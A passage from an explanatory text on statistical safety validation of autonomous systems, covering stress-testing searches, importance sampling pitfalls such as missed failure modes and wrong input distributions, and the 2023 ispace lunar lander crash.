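5. If the run ends in failure, the algorithm loses nothing more. If it ends safely, the algorithm pays a penalty, which is usually larger the farther the system stayed from failure.
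6. The algorithm adjusts its choices to raise the total reward, and the program starts another run. At the end, the program returns the run with the highest total.

The sum of the log densities is the log of the product of the densities, so the failing run with the highest sum is the most likely failure.

The drone meets 25 gusts and crashes if they add up to more than 22.5. A gust of strength d adds −d²/2 to the reward, ignoring a constant that is the same for every run. Twenty-five gusts of 0.9 just reach the limit, for a total of −10.1. Five gusts of 4.5 and twenty of zero also reach it, but their total is −50.6, so that run is about 4 × 10¹⁷ times less likely. The algorithm should therefore end up with a steady wind rather than a few violent gusts. The importance sampling proposal for this drone also worked so well because it shifted each gust by 0.9, so a tester can use the most likely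 failure to decide where to centre a proposal.

The penalty for a safe run has to be large. If the tester subtracts only a tenth of the shortfall below 22.5, a breeze of 0.1 at every step scores about −2.1 without crashing the drone. The most likely crash scores −10.1, so the algorithm would settle on the breeze. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives a penalty of 10,000 for a pole balanced on a cart and an infinite penalty for aircraft.

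Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They had the software only as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so their algorithm chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator instead of the disturbances themselves. It could return to any earlier moment by replaying the same seeds. The algorithm used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a branching record of past choices and revisits promising branches while still trying new ones. It ran 2,000 iterations for each of 100 two-aircraft encounters and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them. In several of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot began to respond.

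The starting state stays fixed within each search, so covering 100 encounters takes 100 searches. The thesis *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation* warns that repeating a search from many slightly different starts could quickly become intractable. *Dynasto* (2026), a method for testing driving software, searches the initial conditions as well as the other vehicle's behaviour. The combined search found about 22% more groups of similar failures than a search over behaviour alone.

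The standard reward does not account for severity, but *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) changes it to include both severity and likelihood.

### Why a search gives no failure rate

If a tester knew each start's failure probability, the fastest way to find a failure would be to repeat the start most likely to cause one, as Uesato and colleagues state. Suppose that controller B again has its second fault, so that a start occurring once in 100,000 trials always destroys the robot. The tester would use that start and find a failure on the first trial. The same would happen if the start occurred once in ten trials or once in a trillion, so the result can't be used to estimate how often B fails. The tester would also never try a slick floor with a weak battery, which causes half of B's failures.

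The 18 near-collisions in 100 encounters are a find rate of this kind. Lee and colleagues also quote tests of a later ACAS X prototype on nearly 6 million simulated encounters, in which the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.7 in 10,000. The find rate is about a thousand times that probability, though the comparison is rough because the versions differ.

Search studies often report the time per failure, which has the same limitation. *SimFusion* (2026), which trains a predictor to reduce the number of runs needed in a detailed driving simulator, took an average of 62 seconds per confirmed failure of the Autoware driving software, including the training. A rival method took 99 seconds, but that difference reflects how quickly each method found failures, not how safe the car was.

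Knowing the most likely failure helps only a little in estimating how often a system fails. Koren and colleagues write that it provides a bound, because no other failure is more likely, but this bound applies to each failure separately and not to their combined probability. If the most likely failing run has a probability of one in a billion and a million others are each half as likely, the system fails about once in 2,000 trials.

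A failure does not always call for a repair, either. Some failures are too improbable to matter, such as the drone's gust of 12. In others, no controller could have done better. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, ran the standard method on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. In the most common type of failure, the car was not at fault. In one run, a pedestrian walked into its side as it drove by. The researchers then counted a collision only if the car had broken a set of driving rules for more than a chosen share of the run. The search then found cases such as a car that failed to stop because of sensor noise, and in most of the collisions the car had broken the rules for over a quarter of the time.

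A search that finds nothing is even harder to interpret. For the other 82 encounters, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near-collision was impossible from that start or the algorithm had missed it. A Stanford AI Lab summary of these methods lists as an open question how sure we can be of safety after an unsuccessful search. Corso and colleagues describe measures of how evenly the trials fill the space of possible disturbances, but filling it takes a great many trials. For example, a grid with ten values for each of ten inputs has 10 billion points. These measures are also based on volume rather than probability, so a small gap could still contain most real operating conditions.

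### Reweighting a stress test

Some stress tests can give a rate after all. Return to the single gust and double its spread. About 1.2% of the trials now crash, some 3,600 times the true rate. If the tester has recorded the distribution of the draws, each crash can be weighted by

w(x) = 2 exp(−3x²/8).

A crash at 4.5 then counts as about a thousandth of a crash, and one at 6 as about 3 millionths. About 17,000 trials, including some 210 crashes, give a relative error of 10%. Reaching the same error took only 510 trials with the proposal centred on 4.5, but 29 million with plain Monte Carlo. This makes 17,000 a very good result for a test that required no assumption about which direction was dangerous.

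Widening the gust distribution further, to a standard deviation of 4.5, would reduce the number of trials needed to about 4,500. But biasing irrelevant inputs increases the number of trials here too. If the tester also doubles the spread of ten such inputs and includes them in the weight, the number rises from 17,000 to about 1.1 million.

Stratified draws are just as easy to convert. The tester multiplies the share of crashes in each band by the band's nominal probability and adds up the results. In the example with four bands, gusts from 4 to 5 have a probability of 31.4 in a million and about 9.9% of them crash the drone, which contributes 3.1 in a million. Gusts above 5 always crash it and contribute another 0.3 in a million. The total is the correct 3.4 in a million, with a relative error of about 9% from the 4,000 trials. A tester who didn't record which band each trial came from would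 have only the overall crash rate of 27%.

Results from conditions that an engineer picked by hand can't be converted into an estimate of failure probability, because those conditions have no sampling probability. The same is true of most searches by optimisation, which concentrate on a few promising areas and may have no chance of visiting others. Testers should therefore record how they drew each trial, with its density under both the sampling distribution and the nominal one. Recording this information during testing takes almost no effort, and it is often impossible to reconstruct later. Testers should record the harmless trials too, because the estimate divides by the total number of trials.

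### When many failures are one finding

A search that has found one failure can produce hundreds more by making small changes to it. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) gives the example of failing scenes that differ only in the angle of a piece of luggage. These have one cause and need one repair, so they should count as one finding. In *Dynasto*, roughly 200 unique failures of each driving system fell into about 12 patterns.

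In a second experiment, Corso, Du and colleagues simulated two cars and two pedestrians. The standard search returned 25 failures, all of which involved a pedestrian moving too close to a stopped car. They then gave the algorithm extra reward for runs unlike the failures it had already found. Of the next 25 failures, 15 were of the same type as before, but in 4 the leading car braked too little for a pedestrian, and in 6 the second car came too close to the first.

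*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) measures such differences by pooling the failures from all the methods compared and grouping similar ones. It then draws equally large samples from each method, so that a method doesn't look more varied just because it found more failures. Coverage is the share of groups that appear in a method's sample. Normalised entropy is 0 if all the failures in the sample fall in one group and 1 if they are spread evenly across all the groups. If we treat the three types of failure at the crossing as groups, the standard search has coverage of one third and entropy of 0, while the modified search has coverage of 1 and entropy of 0.86.

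A method has full coverage here if it found every group of failures that any of the methods found, so a failure mode that they all missed doesn't lower its coverage. The groups depend on what the tester compares. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) counts unique failures by grouping records of the system's behaviour, so two very different starting conditions that lead to the same behaviour count as one failure.

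After failures are grouped, an engineer still has to work out what those in each group have in common. The thesis *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* presents a method that instead generates a description, written as a logical rule about the disturbances. The method optimises the rule so that disturbances that satisfy it produce failures.

### Testing again after a repair

Suppose a plain test of 100,000 trials finds five failures. The developers adjust the system until all five starts pass, rerun the same 100,000 trials, and see no failures. They can't use the rule of three to put the failure rate below 3 in 100,000, because they chose the repair to pass these trials. If they fixed only those exact starts, the rate is still about 5 in 100,000, and a fresh test of the same size would have less than a 1% chance of finding no failures.

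Old failures can guide the search for new ones, even after the system has learned to handle the old cases. In *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022) trained a car's braking controller and fitted a distribution to its failures during training. New starting conditions sampled from that distribution produced a failure after 6 trials on average over ten searches, while plain Monte Carlo took 30,298.

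A tester can't update the old estimate by subtracting the fixed failures, because a repair may create new ones. For example, a car that brakes harder for pedestrians may be hit from behind more often. The tester also can't safely rely on the old proposal distribution, which was fitted to the old failures and may rarely sample the new ones.

Lee and colleagues designed a search for failures that occur in a new version of a system but not in the old one. It simulates both versions side by side with the same random seeds and rewards the search algorithm when only the new version fails. This filters out many unavoidable failures, since the old version must not fail. Some remain because the two simulations can draw different disturbances from the same seed once the aircraft are in different positions.

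Using fresh trials doesn't prevent developers from retesting a system until it passes by chance. A system whose failure rate is exactly at the acceptable limit has a 5% chance of passing a test based on the rule of three. If the developers make 20 repairs that have no effect and run a fresh test after each, the system has a 64% chance of passing at least once. They should therefore report how many times they tested.

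### Choosing between search and estimation

Search is the better use of trials while the design is still changing, because a failing run shows the engineer what to repair and any measured failure rate is out of date after the next repair. Search also works when nobody trusts the nominal distribution. The later ACAS X prototype had a near-collision rate of 1.7 in 10,000 on one set of encounters and 1.9 in 100 on another, so a tester who doesn't know which set resembles real traffic has no single rate to report. A failing encounter from either set can still expose a fault in the software, although the tester needs some idea of p to judge whether the fault is worth fixing.

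Deciding whether to release a system requires an estimate of how many failures to expect in service, and so does comparing systems. On the nearly 6 million encounters, the probability of a near-collision was about 20% lower with ACAS X than with TCAS, the system it was to replace. But a search for encounters in which only ACAS X fails could produce a long list, and someone who saw only that list might well decide to keep TCAS.

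## How can importance sampling give false reassurance?

The proposal centred on gusts of 4.5 worked well because it covered the drone's only failure mode. Suppose the drone is slightly weaker on its other side and also crashes when X is below −4.3 (a negative X is a gust from the left). Such gusts have a probability of 8.5 in a million, so the failure probability rises from 3.4 to about 12 in a million.

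A tester who doesn't know about the left side runs the same 510 trials with the same proposal. The estimate again comes out near 3.4 in a million, with a reported relative error of about 10%. The true rate is 3.5 times as high, but nothing in the results indicates this.

### Unbiased, but almost always too low

The estimate is still unbiased, because the normal proposal is positive everywhere. But a draw below −4.3 lies at least 8.8 standard deviations from the proposal's centre, which happens about 7 times in 10¹⁹ draws. A crash there would have an importance weight of at least 6 trillion, and the estimated probability from 510 trials would exceed 12 billion. Over endless repetitions, these huge overestimates, which no tester will ever see, would exactly balance the estimates that are too low.

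According to the variance formula, reaching a relative error of 10% would take about 2.5 × 10²⁰ trials, compared with 8.4 million for plain Monte Carlo. The tester doesn't notice this because they calculate the variance from the same trials as the estimate, and none of those trials landed on the left. Running more trials makes the wrong estimate look more accurate, since with 51,000 trials the reported error falls to 1% but the estimate is still 3.4 in a million.

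*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that this is typical. It considers a standard normal input that causes failure above γ or below −kγ, with k between 0 and 3, and a proposal centred on γ. The estimate settles at the probability of failure above γ alone. The true ratio of the mean squared weighted outcome to the square of the mean grows exponentially with γ, but the ratio computed from the sample grows only in proportion to γ. For the drone, the true ratio is about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ and the sample ratio is about 6.

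Standard methods for finding a proposal can miss a failure mode and still report a small error. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) includes a test problem with two inputs and two failure modes. The cross-entropy method with a single bell curve found only one mode and gave estimates about 50% too low, mostly with a reported error below 5%. It did well with two bell curves. Subset simulation gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) uses a problem with three modes. As failures get rarer, the failure boundary bends abruptly near the third mode, so an adaptive search easily overlooks that mode.

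A tester who knows both of the drone's failure modes can easily fix the problem by drawing half of the samples from a bell curve centred on 4.5 and half from one centred on −4.3. About 600 trials then give a relative error of 10%.

Missing a mode sometimes makes little difference. If the drone's left side failed only below −5.5, ignoring it would make the estimate less than 1% too low. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, argue that the usual advice to cover every mode is too strict. As failures get rarer, the most likely mode often accounts for nearly all of the failure probability. In one of their examples, the second mode's share fell from 0.8% to 0.0002% as the failure probability fell from about 8 in 1,000 to 16 in a million. In another, though, the main failure point's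 share rose only from 74% to 85% as the probability fell from 3 in 10,000 to 9 in 100 million.

This argument helps only a tester who has found the most likely mode. Suppose the drone's two thresholds were twice as far out, at 9 and −8.6. A tester who centred the draws on −8.6 would miss less than 3% of the failure probability, but one who centred them on 9 would get an estimate 36 times too low. Bai and colleagues say it is safer to cover all the modes when finding them is feasible.

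### Weights that multiply

An estimate can be too low even when the proposal reaches every failure mode. In the earlier example of the drone with one weak side, the tester doubled the spread of the gusts and needed 17,000 trials. Suppose the tester also doubles the spread of 20 inputs that don't affect crashes, such as the colour of the sky in the camera image.

Each extra input multiplies the importance weight by 2 exp(−3x²/8). This multiplies the average weight of the failures that would occur in real operation by 4/√7, or about 1.51. With 20 extra inputs, the average weight grows by a factor of (4/√7)²⁰, or about 3,900, so the test now needs about 67 million trials, more than twice as many as plain Monte Carlo.

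The extra factor in the weight averages 1 over all trials, but in half of them it is below 3 in 10 million. Half of the total comes from about one trial in 4,700. A test of 17,000 trials still produces about 210 crashes, but in about 96% of such tests, none of the crashes is in that small group. The estimates from those tests average about half the true rate, and most are even lower. As with the missed mode, a few very high estimates from the other tests raise the overall average to the true rate.

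The tester can avoid this by leaving irrelevant inputs at their nominal distribution, but has to know which inputs are irrelevant. Sometimes the relevant direction is a combination of inputs, such as the sum of several gusts. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) fits proposals with several components, each describing most of the variation along a few directions.

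Long runs have the same problem if the tester biases the disturbance at every step. Suppose a run has 1,000 independent disturbances, all standard normal and all irrelevant to the crash. Shifting each by 0.1 multiplies the average failure weight by e^0.01 per step, an increase of about 1%. Over 1,000 steps the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. To keep the factor below two, the tester could shift each disturbance by at most about 0.026. Small errors in a learned proposal accumulate similarly.

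Long runs also make a missed mode harder to detect. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) considers trials made of many random draws from four equally likely letters, where the rare event is that some letter makes up at least half of the draws. If the proposal favours one letter, the estimate settles at a quarter of the true probability, with a small reported error. The relative variance from the other three letters grows exponentially with the number of draws per trial. The estimate from a proposal that mixed all four modes stayed within 2% of the exact answer at every trial length calculated.

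### What the usual checks detect

Testers have several ways of checking weighted trials. The table gives typical results for 510 trials with the proposal centred on 4.5.

| Check | Drone crashes only above 4.5 | Drone also crashes below −4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 3.4 in a million | 12 in a million |
| Estimated failure rate | 3.4 in a million | 3.4 in a million |
| Reported relative error | 10% | 10% |
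| Effective sample size, crashes only | 84 | 84 |
| Effective sample size, all trials | about 3 | about 3 |
| Mean weight | about 0.1 | about 0.1 |

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted trials that would be about as informative as the weighted ones. The usual formula is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size equals the number of trials if every weight is the same, and is close to 1 if one weight is much larger than all the others. When it is calculated from the crashes alone, it gives nearly the same information as the reported relative error and misses the same problems. When it is calculated from all the trials, it can be alarmingly low even if the estimate is good. For the drone with one weak side, it is 3 out of 510 because the few lowest gusts carry nearly all of the weight, but those gusts don't crash the drone, so they don't affect the estimate.

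The mean weight should be close to 1, because the expected value of p/q under the proposal is the integral of p, which is 1. A low value means the trials have missed much of the nominal distribution. In the table, the missing part is mostly ordinary, harmless gusts. The check is also far too coarse for rare failures. If the proposal covered everything except gusts below −4.3, the mean weight would average about 0.99999, and the ordinary scatter of the weights would hide the difference from 1.

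Both checks are more useful when the weights are unstable. In the test with 20 irrelevant inputs, 17,000 trials would typically have an effective sample size on the order of ten, which is too small to justify relying on the estimate.

Repeating the test with new random numbers also exposes unstable weights, since the estimates will disagree widely. As with the inverted pendulum, it doesn't expose a missed mode, because every repetition misses the same crashes. Repeating the search for a proposal from different first proposals is more informative. If each search is equally likely to end on the left or the right, ten searches will almost certainly find both sides. But if each search has only a 5% chance of ending on the left, there is about a 60% chance that all ten will miss that side.

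A plain Monte Carlo run alongside the biased test is the only one of these checks that doesn't depend on the proposal. One crash in a strong gust from the left would reveal the missing mode. But a plain run of 510 trials has only a 0.4% chance of producing such a crash, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 350,000 trials. That is far fewer than the 8.4 million plain Monte Carlo needs to estimate the rate with a relative error of 10%, so a plain run may be worth doing to search for missing modes.

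### Keeping a share of ordinary draws

A defensive mixture builds the plain run into the proposal. The tester draws a fixed share d of the trials from the nominal distribution and the rest from a biased proposal q₀. Whichever part a trial came from, its weight uses the density of the whole mixture:

w(x) = p(x) / [(1 − d) q₀(x) + d p(x)] ≤ 1/d.

With a nominal share of 10%, no weight can exceed 10. The average weight of the failures can't exceed 10 either, so the test never needs more than about ten times as many trials as plain Monte Carlo. This protection adds few trials when the biased proposal is good. For the drone with one weak side, the number needed for a relative error of 10% rises from about 510 to 580.

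For the drone with two weak sides, the number falls from 2.5 × 10²⁰ to about 60 million, but a short test still gives the wrong answer. Only one trial in ten is nominal, and 8.5 in a million of those crash on the left, so a left-hand crash occurs about once in 1.2 million trials. A test of 510 trials has about one chance in 2,300 of producing one. The defensive mixture limits the size of the weights, but a test of practical length will probably still miss the missing mode.

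In long runs, the tester should choose between the two distributions once, at the start. Choosing separately for each of 25 gusts would cap each ratio at 10, and so would cap the run's weight only at 10²⁵.

### A bound that allows for the unseen

Dietrich and colleagues use a defensive mixture in their checks of supposedly safe starting states. Their program first learns where failures concentrate and encloses that area in a shape with flat sides. It draws a share α of the trials uniformly from this shape and the rest from the nominal distribution, so the largest possible weight W is 1/(1 − α). Their upper bound, already applied to the single gust, adds two terms to the estimated failure rate: a square-root term that depends on the sample variance, and 7W ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1)), where 1 − β is the confidence level. (This is the form that the proof gives; the displayed theorem places the brackets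 differently.)

In the first test, a car with adaptive cruise control had to brake behind another car and avoid hitting it for 10 seconds. The supposedly safe set was based on braking at 8 metres per second squared, but the simulated car braked at only 3, so starts near the edge of the set led to collisions. The true failure rate was about 0.00845. The gap between the bound and this rate shrank roughly as 1/n, compared with roughly 1/√n for the standard binomial bound, which is calculated from failure counts in plain trials. The 1/n decrease can't continue indefinitely, because the bound's square-root term shrinks only as 1/√n unless the variance is zero.

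The second test used a quadrotor with 12 state variables. It had to stay above 0.92 metres after the first second and below 1.5 metres until the end of a five-second flight. With a million trials, 15% of them drawn from the learned shape, and β set to one in a million, the weighted bound on the failure rate was 0.0138 and the binomial bound was 0.0143. The true failure rate was about 0.0137.

The 0.0138 figure is lower than the formula would normally give. Even if the 15% share had been entirely failures in their natural proportions, the margin above the estimate would have been about 0.0002, which suggests a bound of 0.0139 or more. Rounding and a slightly low estimate could explain the difference, but the learned shape missed some failures, which should have made the margin wider.

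Both systems failed about once in 100 trials, so neither failure was rare. For much rarer failures, the last term of the bound is too large. At 95% confidence, ln(2/β) is about 3.69, and W is always above 1, so this term alone exceeds 8.6/n. Plain Monte Carlo gives a bound of 3/n after n trials without a failure, and only about 7.8/n even after three failures. The weighted bound therefore can't be lower than the plain one unless n plain trials would produce about four or more failures.

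A larger biased share makes this worse. With a nominal share of 10%, W is 10 and the last term exceeds 86/n. The tester would then need at least 8.6 million weighted trials to show that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, while 300,000 plain trials without a failure would be enough.

Even with a better formula, a tester who makes no assumption about where the failures lie can't improve on the rule of three in the worst case. The possible starts can be divided into 100,000 regions, each with a nominal probability of 1 in 100,000. Any proposal gives at least one of these regions no more than 1 in 100,000 of its draws. If all the failures lie in that region, the biased test is no more likely to find them than a plain one.

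Importance sampling saves trials only when the tester knows or assumes something about the failure region. The earlier upper bound of about 5 in a million for the drone, after only 510 trials, relied on the assumption that all gusts below 4.5 were harmless. The drone that also crashes below −4.3 has a true crash rate of 12 in a million, well above that bound. Bai and colleagues give an interval of nearly the same form, with W calculated only from the modes that the proposal covers. They prove that the interval becomes valid as failures get rarer, but only if the proposal covers the most likely modes.

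### Error bounds for learned proposals

Importance sampling is provably unbiased when the proposal distribution is fixed, but in practice a program usually learns the proposal from earlier trials. If those trials are separate from the final ones, the estimate stays unbiased, though its error depends on how well the program learned the proposal.

Aeckerle-Willems, Klebanov and Weissmann (2026), in *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions*, separate two sources of error. They build the proposal by placing a small bump of probability on each of N pilot samples, then draw n new samples from it. One part of the error shrinks as 1/√n, and the other depends on the distance between the learned proposal and the target distribution, which they measure partly by the average area between the two density curves. They also analyse a defensive version that mixes the learned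 proposal with a fixed distribution, and show how to choose the fixed distribution's share.

These results help a tester divide the budget between pilot samples and final trials, but they don't reveal a missed mode, because they assume the pilot samples roughly follow the target. For the drone with two weak sides, the target is the distribution of gusts that cause crashes, and about 72% of it lies on the left. If all pilot samples come from the right, the area between the curves is at least 1.43 out of a possible 2. The error bound would then be suitably large, but the tester can't calculate that area without knowing about the left side.

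The method that produces the pilot samples can also lose a mode. In *Affine Invariant Langevin Dynamics for Rare Event Sampling*, Chakraborty, Harris and colleagues (2026) warn that, without special care, ensemble Kalman methods can distort tail probabilities and merge separate modes into one. These methods adjust a group of samples mainly through its mean and spread.

### Estimating too high on purpose

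A tester who can't find the exact failure region can try to enclose it in a larger one. If the larger region contains every failure, its probability is at least the true failure probability, so an imprecise boundary can overstate the risk but not understate it.

Arief and colleagues do this with an assumption they call orthogonal monotonicity. The tester expresses every input so that zero is mildest and larger values are more extreme. The assumption is that if a start fails, any start at least as extreme in every input also fails. So if a start passes, every start that is milder in all inputs passes too, and a single passing trial rules out failures in the whole box between its starting conditions and zero.

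Suppose this assumption holds on each side of the drone separately, and the drone survives one gust of 4.4 and one of −4.2. Then every gust in between must be safe, and the failure probability can't exceed the probability of a gust outside that range, about 19 in a million. The true rate is 12 in a million, so two trials have given a valid and fairly close upper bound. If the tester had tried only gusts from the right, every gust from the left would still count as a possible crash, and the bound would be above one half. Under this assumption, an unexplored direction makes the estimate uselessly high rather than falsely low.

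With several inputs, the method works in four steps:

1. Run trials and record which starts fail. The starts can come from any search method, including one that has missed a mode.
2. Train a neural network to separate failures from passes, then adjust its threshold until everything it classifies as safe lies inside the cleared boxes.
3. Find the most likely point in each part of the region that remains, and centre a bell curve on each of these points.
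4. Use importance sampling with this mixture to estimate the probability of the enclosed region.

The last step needs no further simulator runs, because the network classifies each draw as inside or outside the region. Without the network, the union of boxes has a jagged boundary and far too many points for the third step. In the problem with two inputs, the boxes alone gave 64 points, while the network gave the correct two.

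The upper bound stayed above the true rate in every version of that problem, even though the first step used trials from the cross-entropy search that had found only one mode. The bound from the boxes alone was up to a hundred times looser than the bound with the network.

In a second example, an automated car followed a human driver whose acceleration changed at random every four seconds for a minute. The network reduced the number of points from 5,644 to 42. Plain Monte Carlo produced no crashes, so there was no known rate to compare the bounds with. Arief and colleagues describe this task as only close to monotone, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

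Many systems, such as the robot whose gait shakes it only at one moderate speed, violate the assumption more clearly. A successful trial at high speed would wrongly clear that moderate speed, and the supposed upper bound could fall below the true rate. A tester can check for violations by running some trials inside the cleared boxes, but a narrow band of failures there is as hard to find as any other rare failure.

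The enclosure also gets looser as the number of inputs grows. If each input is equally likely to take any value in its range, a successful trial at 80% of the range in every input clears 64% of the possible starts with two inputs, but only about 3.5% with 15. *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (Arief, 2025), a set of slides for a Stanford course, lists looseness in many dimensions and the difficulty of guaranteeing the enclosure as the method's main limitations. Arief recommends the method when an upper bound is enough, but not when the tester needs an accurate failure rate.

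## What if the assumed starting conditions are wrong?

The checks and bounds for weighted trials all assume that the nominal distribution p is correct. Every importance weight depends on p, so an error in p directly affects the estimate, and nothing in the trials reveals the error.

Suppose the drone crashes only in gusts above 4.5, but real gusts have a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of the assumed 1. The threshold is then only 3.75 standard deviations from the mean, and the true failure probability is 88 in a million, about 26 times the 3.4 in a million that the tester calculated. The test of 510 trials still gives 3.4 in a million with a reported relative error of 10%, because that error covers only the random scatter of the trials. As with a missed failure mode, running more trials would not correct the estimate.

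The failure probability is this sensitive because a bell curve falls steeply in its tail. Near a standard deviation of 1, each 1% error in the standard deviation changes the failure probability by about 21%. To keep the resulting error in the failure probability to 10%, the tester needs about 22,000 independent gust measurements. The table assumes that the measured standard deviation is exactly 1 and that gusts follow a bell curve.

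| Gust measurements | 95% range for the standard deviation | Matching failure probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.88 to 1.16 | 0.15 to 54 in a million |
| 1,000 | 0.96 to 1.05 | 1.3 to 8.4 in a million |
| 22,000 | 0.99 to 1.01 | 2.8 to 4.1 in a million |

Someone with 100 wind measurements and 510 trials should therefore spend the rest of the budget on measuring wind.

### Inputs that vary together

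Testers often model each input separately and multiply the probabilities, which treats the inputs as independent. Suppose the gust X is the sum of two parts, each with a variance of one half. If the parts are independent, X has a standard deviation of 1. If their correlation is 0.44, the standard deviation is 1.2 and the failure probability is again 26 times higher, even though the tester measured each part perfectly.

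With many inputs, a much weaker correlation can have a large effect. The drone that meets 25 gusts crashes if they add up to more than 22.5. A correlation of just 0.018 between every pair of gusts makes a crash 26 times as likely, and successive gusts in real wind could easily be more correlated than that.

Controller B has the same problem with its floor and battery. If one start in 20 has a slick floor, one in 50 has a weak battery, and the two are independent, then one start in 1,000 has both and is dangerous. But cold mornings may cause both. If half of the weak batteries occur on slick floors, one start in 100 is dangerous, and B destroys a robot once in 10,000 trials instead of once in 100,000.

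### Where nominal distributions come from

Testers build p from operating logs, sensor specifications and expert judgement. All three provide more information about ordinary conditions than about the tail.

A log of 10,000 gusts will contain, on average, 0.03 gusts above 4.5, so the tester's figure for such gusts comes from a curve fitted to much weaker ones. Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, studied how much this matters when a failure depends on the sum of many independent inputs. If the inputs have light tails, as a bell curve does, the sum usually gets too large because many inputs are somewhat high, and logs contain plenty of such values. If the inputs have heavy tails, a single enormous value usually causes the failure, and the log may not contain one.

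In one experiment, Huang and colleagues added up ten inputs, set the failure probability at about 1 in 100,000, and drew the inputs directly from logged values. With light tails, 1,000 logged values gave roughly the right answer, but with heavy tails the estimates were still far too low at 100,000 values and needed about a million to be as accurate. Confidence intervals made by resampling the log didn't expose the problem. In a heavy-tailed example with a similar failure probability, they often missed the true rate unless the log had about 10 million values. Huang and colleagues recommend testing the data for heavy tails first and, if the tails are heavy, using a log with well over n/r values, where n is the number of inputs and r is the failure probability. For 25 gusts and a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, that means well over 2.5 million logged gusts.

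A sensor specification typically describes a sensor in good working order. Suppose it correctly gives the standard deviation of that sensor's error as 1, but one reading in 1,000 comes from a partly blocked sensor whose error has a standard deviation of 3. The overall standard deviation rises only to 1.004, but the probability of an error above 4.5 rises from 3.4 to 70 in a million.

An expert's range can be too narrow or too wide. If the tester samples gusts evenly from a range of −4 to 4, the failure probability is zero, but with a range of −6 to 6 it is 12.5%. The result also applies only to starting conditions within the range. Dietrich and colleagues kept their quadrotor's starting roll, pitch and yaw angles between −0.05 and 0.05, so their failure rate does not cover starts at larger angles.

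### Extrapolating from moderately extreme data

Extreme value theory is the standard way to estimate probabilities beyond the largest recorded values. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) describes its two common forms. With block maxima, the analyst splits the record into equal periods, such as days, and fits a generalised extreme value distribution to the largest value in each. With peaks over threshold, the analyst keeps every value above a threshold u and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses:

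P(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. A positive ξ gives a heavy tail that falls as a power of y, a ξ of zero gives an exponential tail, and a negative ξ gives a tail that stops at a maximum value. For most standard distributions, the distribution of the excesses approaches this form as the threshold rises.

Suppose the tester has 100,000 recorded gusts from the original bell curve, doesn't know its shape, and wants the probability of a gust above 4.5. About 2,275 of the gusts exceed 2. Matching the mean and variance of their excesses gives ξ = −0.11 and a probability of 1.2 in a million, about a third of the true value. The fitted curve also gives zero probability to any gust above 5.8. With a threshold of 3, the same calculation gives 3.2 in a million, which is nearly right. But only about 135 gusts exceed 3, so ξ has a standard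 error of about 0.08. Lowering or raising ξ by that much would change the answer to about 0.6 or 7.5 in a million.

A larger log does not remove the bias caused by a low threshold, and can make it harder to notice. Huang and colleagues fitted generalised Pareto tails to heavy-tailed data and computed 95% confidence intervals for the failure probability. When they fitted the top 5% of a million values by maximum likelihood, none of the intervals contained the true probability. When they fitted only the top 0.5%, 97% of the intervals contained it, though over just 30 repetitions.

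The theory also assumes that the data come from unchanging conditions and that the largest values have the same causes as the moderately large ones. No calculation on the moderate values can confirm the second assumption. For example, years of records from calm-weather flights would not help estimate the largest values in a thunderstorm.

Traffic researchers apply the theory to outcomes instead of inputs. They measure how close vehicles come to colliding, for example by the time left before impact, and extrapolate from near misses to crashes. The review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes a study that did this with data from automated vehicles on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. The approach needs no nominal distribution, because real traffic supplies the conditions. But it assumes that a crash is a more extreme near miss, which is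 doubtful when a driver has fallen asleep. *NsBM-GAT* (2025) adds that the usual linear formulas for the effects of speed and spacing cannot capture how several surrounding vehicles interact.

### A cliff on the way to the landing site

In April 2023, a lunar lander built by the Tokyo company ispace crashed during its descent. ispace (2023) linked the crash to gaps in its simulations. On the way to the landing site, the lander flew over the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 kilometres high, and its measured altitude jumped. The software was designed to reject altitude readings too far from its own estimate, in case the sensor failed, so it wrongly classified the sensor as faulty and ignored its later readings. When the software's altitude estimate reached zero, the lander was still about 5 kilometres up. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell.

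ispace named a change of landing site, made after the critical design review, as a major contributing factor in the failure of its Hakuto-R M1 lander. The company had run many landing simulations but concluded that they did not adequately include the terrain along the route. The timing of the change is less clear. SpacePolicyOnline's *Japanese Lunar Lander Hakuto-R M1 Failed Due to Software Error* dates it to February 2021, but in the company's wording that is when the review ended. According to the newsletter Moon Monday, chief technology officer Ryo Ujiie said ispace chose the final site only a month before the December 2022 launch, and the extensive testing had been for an earlier site on a plain.

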